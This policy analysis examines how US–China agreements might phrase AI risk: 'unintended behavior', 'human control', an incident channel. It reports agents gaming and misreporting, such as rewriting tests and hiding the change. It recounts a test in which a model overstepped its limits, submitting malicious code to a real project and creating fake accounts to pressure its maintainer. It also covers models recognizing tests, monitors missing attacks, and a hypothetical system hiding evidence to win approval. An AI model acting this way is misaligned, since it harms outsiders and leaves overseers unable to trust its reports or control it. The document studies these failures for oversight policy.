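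Reward hacking makes the word "malfunction" harder to apply. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that what users see as a malfunction comes from a policy that training selected because it scored well with graders. On this view, nothing broke, because the developer trained for high scores and got them.

Reward hacking is unintended in the sense that the developer wanted high scores as a sign of good work, not as a substitute for it. Suppose a school pays its teachers according to exam results and then discovers that some of them have been changing their pupils' answers. The head did not intend that, but she could have foreseen it, and dismissing one teacher will not help much if she keeps the pay scheme. Calling reward hacking unintended is likewise accurate, as long as nobody concludes that the developer had no part in it.

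### Four causes of the same damage

If an agent reports that it has repaired a program but the owner finds the program still broken, the mismatch could have at least four different causes.

| Cause | What the agent did | How to recognize it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault | Misread a damaged file of test results | It disappears when someone repeats the task | Repair the component |
| Badly specified goal | Was told only to make the tests pass, so rewrote the tests | It stops when someone corrects the instructions | Write better instructions |
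| Wrongly learned goal | Was told to leave the tests alone, but rewrote them | It continues under clear instructions | Change the training |
| Deliberate deception | Rewrote the tests and hid the change from the owner | The agent's account conflicts with the record of its actions | Use checks that do not rely on the agent's word |

The distinction between the second and third rows matters in practice. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even when they mention those instructions in their reasoning, so clearer instructions alone would not have stopped them.

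In its plain sense, "unintended behavior" covers the first three rows of the table. The fourth is less clearly covered, because an official may take "unintended" to mean accidental, and an agent that conceals its work does so deliberately. Writing "unintended by users and developers" would remove the doubt. The phrase is also too broad at the top of the table, where it includes every ordinary software error, so two delegations could spend a year of meetings on those errors without discussing wrongly learned goals.

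The International AI Safety Report defines "loss of control" much more narrowly, as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Gray Swan's file-deleting agent falls far short of that, since its owner could have stopped it at any moment. Yet Gray Swan lists its cheating test under "Loss of control", among the catastrophic risks it tracks, presumably because it regards cheating as an early sign of something worse. Governments that disagree about the term could still exchange the same figures under the heading of unintended behavior, and each could draw its own conclusions from them.

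### Mythos 5 in the British test

An incident in July 2026 shows how much work it can take to tell these causes apart. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation.

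In October, AISI published its investigation of the causes, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The investigators replayed the attack in a simulator with no internet connection. Mythos 5 had been working from a summary of its own earlier steps, and the investigators added facts to this summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then asked the model about the situation and, separately, let it carry on with its task.

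After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 additions. The investigators then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, which stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

These replays rule out a random fault, which would not have recurred so consistently. Poor instructions may explain part of the behavior, since an explicit order usually worked. But a model that can state a limit and then crosses it has probably learned something its developer did not want. The investigators suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks and so favored reasoning that reached convenient conclusions, which they call "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was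 simulated, although many human programmers use them too. The investigators listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They did not have detailed information about the training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

Deliberate deception is harder to judge. The fake accounts were meant to mislead the maintainer. But a biased conclusion in a model's reasoning is different from a lie to its testers, and the investigators do not say that Mythos 5 knew the truth and hid it.

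If officials call this incident a malfunction, they will look for the part that failed and find it in the test environment, which let a model with no safeguards reach the internet. The remedy is then to close the connection, strengthen the sandbox and monitor the tests. AISI has done extensive work of this kind, and AISI (2026) describes it as essential no matter how well a model behaves. But once the connection is closed, officials can treat the incident as resolved.

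If they call it misalignment, the matter remains unresolved, because the same model might do something similar for a customer whose computers are connected to the internet. Anthropic would then need to change how it trains its models, and other developers would have reason to check theirs. The investigators ran eight models through 100 similar simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four others did so in between 0.3% and 8% of runs, and two never did. The weakness therefore appeared in more than one test and in more than one company's models, though the figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because that model usually said the results it saw were fabricated.

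Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also identified the situation as a possible alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or had become better at recognizing a test. A government that received only the falling attack rates would probably assume the models had become safer.

Monitoring can also fail to catch unintended behavior. Anthropic had a similar incident with Mythos 5 and concluded that its monitor would probably have missed it, because the model's reasoning made the attack look permissible. Under an agreement to share reports of unintended behavior, developers would report only the behavior that someone had recognized as unintended.

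### A bug to patch, or evidence to collect

The phrase's mildness is also its weakness, because "unintended behavior" sounds like a bug, which people expect engineers to patch and move on from. A government could report an incident, announce that the developer had fixed the test environment, and consider its duty done, even though the model still had the aim that produced the incident.

Patches work up to a point. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that graded the work. Simple changes to the environment that made the shortcuts harder to use cut cheating by 87.7%, from roughly 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models completed their tasks just as often. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*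 suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while they can still find an honest solution. This is worrying because developers are giving agents longer and harder work every few months. Developers also have reason not to rely on patches alone because, as Faisal reports, research that Anthropic published in August found that models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

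The best reply to the objection is that the phrase "unintended behavior" lets governments collect evidence before they agree on what the evidence means, and Lewis's complaint about missing data suggests that they badly need to. On 4 August, AISI published its report of what Mythos 5 had done, but it did not publish its analysis of the alignment failures until 23 October. If governments had agreed to share cases of misalignment, one could have waited those eleven weeks and then argued that the cause was still only a hypothesis. With an agreement to share unintended behavior, it would have had something to report on the first day.

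"Unintended behavior" is also closer in meaning to "misalignment" than it sounds. AISI defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes staying within the limits people have set for it. By that definition, repeated unintended behavior is the observable sign of misalignment. An engineer who reads the phrase this way will look for a cause in the model, even if the official who signed the text was thinking of bugs.

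The reply is convincing only if the reports contain enough detail for someone to work out the cause later. "An agent malfunctioned and we have fixed it" would be useless. A useful report would answer four questions:

- Did the behavior recur when someone repeated the task?
- Had anyone told the system not to do it?
- Did the system's own account match the record of its actions?
- Did the system suspect that it was in a test?

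None of these questions uses the word "misalignment", and an engineer in either country could answer them without conceding anything about the future of AI. The answers would be much easier to share than the underlying records. Even AISI and Anthropic, which were working together closely, let only a small number of researchers see the unredacted transcripts, and Washington and Beijing are unlikely to share more with each other. At the October event, Kyle Chan suggested starting with limited information about incidents of concern, including what was already public, which he called "selective sharing". Sharing the four answers would be a sensible next step.

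Without such details, the objection seems stronger than the reply. Governments would accumulate a list of closed cases that might reassure them for the wrong reasons. The sentence their leaders sign does not determine which of these will happen, so the form officials use to report an incident may matter more.

### What the phrase covers

Both governments might be able to sign this sentence: "The two sides will exchange information about unintended behavior by advanced AI systems." Its plain meaning covers cases B and C.

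"Unintended behavior" describes Case B, the agent that attacks outside systems, almost exactly, since nobody asked for the attack. The official has reason to investigate and to warn the other government, even if the victim was never a customer and the laboratory never meant to sell the agent. The phrase fits Case C nearly as well, because a model that acts differently after release is doing something its developer did not want. It applies whatever the cause, so an official could raise the matter without first deciding whether anyone had lost control.

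The criminals in case A intended their attack on the hospital, and the stolen model did what they asked. In case E, the military system may be working as its designers planned, but the officer cannot tell whether it is. A sentence about the system's behavior gives readers no reason to ask what he can check.

Case D comes close. Nobody wants a laboratory's models to pass flaws on to their successors, but "behavior" suggests something a system has visibly done, and a flaw can pass through several generations before any model acts on it. An official reading the sentence would wait for an event. Drafters could add "and about tests for it, including on models in internal use", which would give both governments a reason to ask for such tests before anything had happened. The companies would object to questions about unreleased models, but they would only have to provide test results, which some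 already publish for the models they sell.

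## Keeping AI under human control

American and Chinese leaders have found it easier to endorse human control of AI than to use a term like "unintended behavior", which describes something that has gone wrong. The statement that people should stay in control of AI comes closest to having both presidents' support. Human control means that people keep the power to decide or to override, and how much control they have depends on what they can check. Xi has called for human control of AI in general, and according to Bessent, Trump has accepted it for military decisions. In 2024, Biden and Xi accepted it only for the decision to use nuclear weapons.

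### The nuclear sentence of November 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same words but uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

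The two accounts differ in what surrounds that sentence. In the American one, the presidents also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and stressed that military AI should develop "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese one leaves out both points and keeps the friendlier ones about cooperation and "AI for good for all". Less than four hours later, the ministry published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which a spokesperson made both points in nearly the same words as the American account. Beijing evidently did not object to them, but a Chinese official who read only the ministry's first account would not learn what Xi had agreed about military AI.

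Neither government's sentence on nuclear weapons mentions AI. The link to AI comes from the surrounding paragraph, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made it explicit by adding "instead of AI". *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording does not restrict AI inside nuclear command, control and communications, the network through which leaders learn of an attack and send their orders.

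Suppose an AI system that analyzes satellite data wrongly reports two hundred incoming missiles, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's English account. The Chinese clause is 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下. Xi had used the same clause in Shanghai in July, as China's state broadcaster reported, and something close to it at the White House in September.

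Bessent described a different point of agreement on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne reported him as saying the two presidents shared the view that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He said they also agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

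These versions require very different amounts of human involvement. If a general orders an air campaign on Monday and software chooses four hundred targets during the week, a rule that a human must be involved in "any" military decision requires somebody to look at all four hundred. If a human must be involved only in launching a major operation, Monday's order is enough. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since even the technician who switches the software on is involved. Bessent's first version refers to decisions that the AI makes, which suggests that the human takes part in a decision somebody would otherwise have left to the machine.

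Xinhua attributes the general sentence to Xi alone, and neither its English nor its Chinese account of the meeting mentions military decisions. In the Chinese account, but not the English one, Trump names "super intelligence" (超级智能), along with farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation. The military wording comes from an American official who spoke for both presidents, and neither side's account confirms the other's. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

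### Why leaders like the phrase

Leaders who promise human control affirm their own authority. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to delegate important decisions. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order the use of nuclear weapons. An American president has the same sole authority, so each leader was promising to keep a power that he already had and did not want to share.

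The phrase also suits Trump's stated aims. Before the May summit, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) pointed out that he had called for arms control talks with China and Russia, and that reaffirming human control would serve the same goals.

Accepting this wording also does not mean conceding a present danger, because "remains" implies that AI is under control today. No laboratory has to admit that one of its models escaped from a test, and Trump, who treats the danger as small and already managed, could agree without changing his mind. Xi's September version sounds even more administrative. In Xinhua's report of the White House talks, he called for maintaining human 管控 (guankong) of AI technology. The word means management and control together, and Xinhua used it again in November for how governments should handle their disagreements.

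"Human control" is harder to agree on once it has to be defined in detail, because neither military is likely to welcome a definition that slows it down. China and the United States both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at an international summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, although the Chinese delegate promoted "human-centered" military AI there. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to remove requirements that keep a human "in the loop" when the armed forces use its models. In September 2026, China's minister of state security wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

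### Approving, stopping and understanding

"Human control" can mean approval (a person approves each action before it happens), override (a person can refuse, interrupt or switch off the system) or judgment (a person understands enough to tell whether what the system proposes is right). A system may be subject to some of these without the others.

| Situation | Approval | Override | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
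| An air-defense battery fires automatically, but its crew can halt it | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| An agent copies itself to computers its developer cannot reach | No | No | Perhaps |
| An officer approves recommendations he cannot check (case E) | Yes | Yes | No |

Case E is the most deceptive of these because the officer appears from outside to be in control. For example, his system might use thousands of intercepted calls to rank buildings by the chance that an enemy commander is inside. For each building, he sees an address, a photograph and a figure such as "93%". Nothing happens until he presses a key, and he may decline. But he cannot listen to the calls and does not know how the system arrived at that figure.

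Suppose ten of every hundred recommendations are wrong. If the officer approves them all, ten wrong strikes go ahead. If he refuses ten at random to show he is using his discretion, he will on average stop one wrong strike and nine right ones. His approval helps only if he has information of his own. With live video that exposes half of the errors, for example, he could stop five of the ten wrong strikes. No version of the leaders' wording mentions such information.

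### How often people follow bad advice

An officer with good information might still defer to the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice even when there is reason to doubt it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing case E. More than 500 people played a drone operator. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one image again without its mark and had to say which it was and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. They made every final decision themselves, but after the random advice their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

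The participants were students and online volunteers, and no lives depended on their answers. Trained professionals do better, but bad advice can mislead them too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a course in using AI. For half of them, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice was sound. They were free to ignore the advice and evidently sometimes did, since otherwise their scores would have been much lower.

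In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after receiving advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. This offers some hope for training, but a one-day course might make officers trust AI more than they would with either no training or much more of it.

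None of these experiments reproduces a command post, where an officer may have used a system for years and learned its weaknesses. The officer may also be tired, short of time and afraid of having to explain to a superior why he overruled a machine that was usually right. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists the erosion of human oversight among the main risks of AI-powered weapons, along with unexpected escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings, but it argues this case without measuring the risks.

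An army could measure for itself how well its officers check an AI system's recommendations. During exercises, it could plant recommendations it knew to be wrong and count how many the officers refused. If they caught only two in a hundred, their approval would be a formality. Neither government would want to publish its results, but the two could share the method without revealing them.

### Who decides, and what the system is trying to do

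Even an officer who catches most errors can judge only what the system shows him. If its developers rewarded it during training whenever an officer approved a recommendation, it may have learned to leave out doubtful evidence because officers approve more often without it. This would be misalignment, since the developers wanted good recommendations but the system pursues approval. The officer would still have full formal control, because no strike could go ahead without his approval.

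The same thing can happen outside warfare, such as in a laboratory where models propose the experiments. A manager may approve every proposal and never learn which experiments the models filtered out.

Human control is a rule about who decides, not about what the system is trying to do. A government could enforce it strictly without asking how the system was trained. An inspector sent to confirm that a human had approved each strike would find the approvals in order even if the system had been hiding evidence. The term "unintended behavior" covers this problem better, because an engineer who learned of the hidden evidence would recognize that nobody had asked for that and would look for the cause.

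A human decision is still worth having because it gives a court or a parliament someone to question afterwards, and because it slows down an exchange between two automated systems that might otherwise escalate in seconds. But it could provide both benefits even if the system the person uses were badly misaligned.

### Taking "always" seriously

Xi's sentence is much broader than the military understanding, and it is the basis for the best defense of the human control wording. Anyone who promises that AI will always remain under human control also promises to prevent loss of control, whether it comes from deception, self-copying or a laboratory that stopped checking its models. The promise covers AI beyond weapons, and "always" includes the time before release.

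Xi's Shanghai speech supports this reading. The clause ended a passage on AI's "inherent" and "secondary" risks that called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These measures suit the risk of a system slipping out of control better than the risk of an officer acting too hastily. Xi also listed misuse separately, both in Shanghai and in September, so he apparently did not use "human control" to mean preventing criminal misuse.

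Promising to prevent loss of control and promising to keep AI under control are logically equivalent, but they can lead officials to do different things. An official who must prevent loss of control has to ask what it would look like, and may draw up a list of warning signs, as Kelly and his colleagues did. If the promise is to keep AI under control, the official can report that it is, and the wording doesn't require anyone to question that report until something goes badly wrong.

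Drafters could narrow the gap by borrowing from the same speech. They could write "Ensure, through technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, that AI always remains under human control", which would give officials specific measures to carry out. Beijing could hardly object to measures from Xi's own list. The wording omits the first item on that list, laws and regulations, because Trump is most likely to refuse it.

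### Extending the nuclear statement

Sun Chenghao, of the same Tsinghua center as Xiao Qian, wants to extend the Lima sentence to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and to take it to the United Nations. Sun also wants to add detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling the risks. *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarizes the articles, published just before the May summit, in which Sun made these proposals.

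Extending the pledge to other nuclear powers has American support. Breaking Defense (2025) carried a similar proposal and noted that France and Britain had already issued their own statements. Russia would be harder to bring in, but Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms for more than an hour in Shenzhen on the day of Xi's statement, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). That meeting was an obvious place to raise the idea. More signatures would make the norm harder to abandon but would not widen what it covers, so five leaders who had each promised to make the decision to use nuclear weapons themselves could still receive the same kind of false warning.

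The vertical extension would address that problem. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests the two governments agree on red lines instead. One red line could, for example, allow AI to sort satellite images but require people to confirm a warning from another source before it reaches the president. CNAS similarly wants to move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could deal with the details. In War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp described China's agreement at Lima, which they had called for beforehand, as a valuable first step with much work left to do.

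In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of essays by one American and one Chinese author who had both taken part in its Track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into someone else's hands, and the country under attack might not know whether the attack was accidental or ordered. The phrase "exceed its instructions" describes misalignment in a text about military authority without using the word.

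Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan proposes red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. Jiang also proposes protection for energy, finance and health care, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without that definition, the two countries could use the same words to justify very different amounts of machine autonomy.

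That would be the most useful of these proposals for case E, and it may also be the hardest to carry out. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) observes that Chinese experts have begun to define "meaningful human control", a phrase their American counterparts do not use. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons instead uses "appropriate levels of human judgment". The two phrases are closer than they look, because control means little without judgment, and a definition could use both. It would have to specify at least three things: what the person sees besides the recommendation, how long the person has to decide, and how often people in that position catch a planted error.

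Neither government has publicly endorsed the essays, which would go to very different offices in the two capitals. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles, and China's disarmament ambassador told a United Nations meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. Washington divides the subject among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon.

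### The narrow and general forms on the five cases

The narrow form is a promise that humans will make, or take part in, nuclear or other military decisions. Read plainly, it covers none of the five cases. The criminals in case A are not an army, and cases B, C and D concern models that a company is testing, selling or using for research. It misses even case E, which seems to fit it best, because a human is involved in every decision and Bessent's wording requires no more than that. Jiang's definition would cover case E if it required the officer to be able to check what he approves.

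Sisson's rule would also cover part of case B, because an agent that attacked a power grid without orders would have made a decision reserved for people. The rule might not apply if the agent attacked a software company instead.

Xi's general form covers cases B, C and D, the same three as the plain wording about loss of control. It is slightly stronger on case B, because a laboratory that switched off its agent within the hour could hardly argue that the agent had "always" been under control. The government would have reason to warn the victim's country and to examine the agent.

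Case C is less certain. A model that behaves differently after release may still be under control in that its developer can withdraw it. But a government that wants to keep it under control has a reason to continue testing it. In case D, "always" includes the months before release, and an official could reasonably ask how far people control research that models mostly do on their own. A developer would answer that its staff approve the results, and the officer in case E would give the same answer.

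Neither the general form nor the plain wording covers Case A, because the criminals control the stolen model. The phrase "under the control of those legally responsible for it" would exclude the criminals and still sound like a promise to stay in charge. The general form also doesn't cover Case E, because the officer can refuse the AI's recommendation. Adding that people must be "able to check what it recommends" would cover his case, but each army would then have to ask how many of its own officers could do this.

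## One agreement under two names, and a channel for "incidents"

Human control is a condition that governments promise to maintain. Trump and Xi promised less in the agreement they reached in Washington in September 2026, which sets up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for "incidents". The agreement describes no particular danger, and the two governments used different names for the technology when they announced it.

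### The two texts side by side

The American text appeared late on Friday 25 September in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Chinese text followed on Saturday as the seventh of eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the same sentences about AI. The table below compares the two governments' wording, as reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

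| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

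The sentences are so similar that officials must have worked from a common draft, but the small differences could still matter. In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese one the two sides have agreed to create it. A meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), a looser English version, uses "AI-related incidents", which is broader than "AI incidents". For example, a dispute over smuggled chips is related to AI, but few people would call it an AI incident.

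The two governments' accounts differ most on what to call the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. China's list of outcomes, issued the next day, includes no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

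### What "super intelligence" refers to

Trump complained about the term "AI" on social media and proposed a replacement. He then used the new name at the UN General Assembly in September, where he "renamed" the technology, as The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) put it.

Trump's term covers AI in general, including a bank's chatbot, and not just superintelligence in the specialists' sense. The White House website offers convincing evidence. In late September, the first priority in its menu was "Lead the World in AI". On the page for the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), published on 19 November, that item reads "Lead the World in SI" but still links to the same page on technology policy. Further down, the menu still lists AI.gov. The joint sentences also support this reading, because if "SI" meant only systems cleverer than people, the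 two governments would have announced two different channels.

Chinese journalists tend to treat "super intelligence" (超级智能) as Trump's own term. For example, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), puts it in quotation marks.

The renaming will usually do no harm, but it could be misread in two ways. An American company that did not want to report an incident could argue that its model is not superintelligent by any ordinary definition. A specialist who read "risks related to SI" in the usual technical sense would think the White House meant the most alarming danger in the field, when it was only using a new name for AI.

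### Constructive ambiguity in a procedure

Washington and Beijing have long used constructive ambiguity, which is wording left vague so that both can sign it. In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses 承认, which can also mean "recognizes". The two governments have disagreed about that verb for decades without having to settle it.

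The 1979 sentence could stay vague because it states a position. An incident channel is a procedure, and a duty officer who may have to decide within the hour whether to call Beijing needs clear criteria for using it.

It is also unclear how much of the vagueness in September was deliberate. Negotiators may leave out a definition because they disagree about it, or because they have only five days before a summit and never get to it. A gap left for lack of time may be easy to fill, but a deliberate one hides a dispute. Either way, the texts leave four practical questions open.

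Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found no definition of "incident" in the American fact sheet, and the Chinese list has none either. The Chinese word is 事件 (shijian), which covers any event or incident, including a political one. It implies nothing about fault, unlike 事故 (shigu), an accident. A commentary published a few days later, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), lists false information, leaks of personal data, biased algorithms and malicious misuse among the risks of AI. A Chinese official who used the commentary as a guide might want to warn Washington about a wave of faked videos, which an American official might regard as a matter of free speech.

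Some threshold is necessary. Even at the 0.8% cheating rate that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, a million tasks a day would produce 8,000 cases of cheating, and no government wants to hear about all of them.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrases Bessent as speaking of each side warning the other about incidents involving "its models". That wording works for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. But suppose an American company downloads a Chinese open-weight model, retrains it and runs it on servers in Ireland, where it attacks a bank in Shanghai. Washington could call it a Chinese model while Beijing calls it an American agent, leaving it unclear which side has to report the attack.

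Each government also has to choose an office to handle incident calls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the earlier round of AI talks for the United States, while at least four Chinese ministries and agencies played supporting roles. It adds that Beijing treated those talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialized channel for managing risk. In 2026 the US Treasury has led. The two armed forces also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, so an incident with a military AI system could go through either the AI channel or the military one. Each side could also end up waiting for the other to use the channel it expected.

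Neither text sets a deadline for reporting an incident. Bessent has called for prompt warnings, but a developer may know within minutes that its agent has attacked somebody and need months to find out why. In its investigation of Mythos 5, the UK institute took until October to explain an event from July. A duty to report promptly is practical only if the first report can leave out the cause.

Public statements do not explain what follows a warning, as EconoTimes noted a week after Bessent's speech. The government that receives one might want to ask questions, see records of what the system did, or ask for a shutdown. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. An American official could easily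 see a Chinese request to suspend a model as such a scheme.

### From a "notification mechanism" to "minimum guardrails"

After the May summit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The channel became public on 20 September, when Bessent told reporters in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky reported. By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc.

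Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reported a more specific purpose for that weekend's talks, which was to reach a common understanding of the main AI risks, such as 失控智能體 ("out-of-control agents"). That would have put loss of control near the center of the dialogue. Five days later, neither government's text contained the phrase or Bessent's reference to national security. The final wording was broader than his proposal because any incident might qualify, but it gave officials less guidance on which ones did.

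Trump did not want more than that. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave SI where it was and added, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Xi's call in July for laws, technical monitoring and early warning.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). Keeping human judgment "in command" is a stronger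 requirement than having humans "involved", the word he used ten days later about military decisions. He also described the channel as one for "serious" incidents, which restored a threshold, though a different one from September's. A model sabotaging its developer's safety research would be serious by most standards, but an official might not see it as an immediate threat to national security.

The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to 凤凰网, he called on the two countries to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences. Its account includes nothing from him about the channel, but says Bessent hoped to build one for 风险通报, "risk notification". Taken literally, that would be more useful than incident notification, because a risk exists before anything has happened. But the phrase is one reporter's paraphrase, and neither government has used it in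 an agreed text.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC News that the two had discussed the subject. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented this as an agreement to establish guardrails. B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report that relies on Reuters, supports a weaker claim. In that account, Trump said the two leaders thought guardrails, at least at a minimal level, were positive. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

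Two presidents can agree that guardrails are good without agreeing to build any. Xinhua's one sentence on AI from the same meeting mentions safety risks and human control but not minimum guardrails. Still, in eight weeks Trump went from expecting no guardrails to telling an American television audience that a few would be welcome. He said this on the same day that he attacked regulation in front of other leaders. "Minimum guardrails" may be politically safe enough for him to repeat, but the phrase covers nothing until somebody defines the minimum.

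### Whether the November session took place

Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November, but it is not clear that one took place. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Afterwards he named the understanding on military decisions among the trip's major achievements, but AsiaOne's report of his interview doesn't mention a separate session, a definition of an incident or progress on the channel. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should discuss next. Its photo caption still described the next exchange as set for November.

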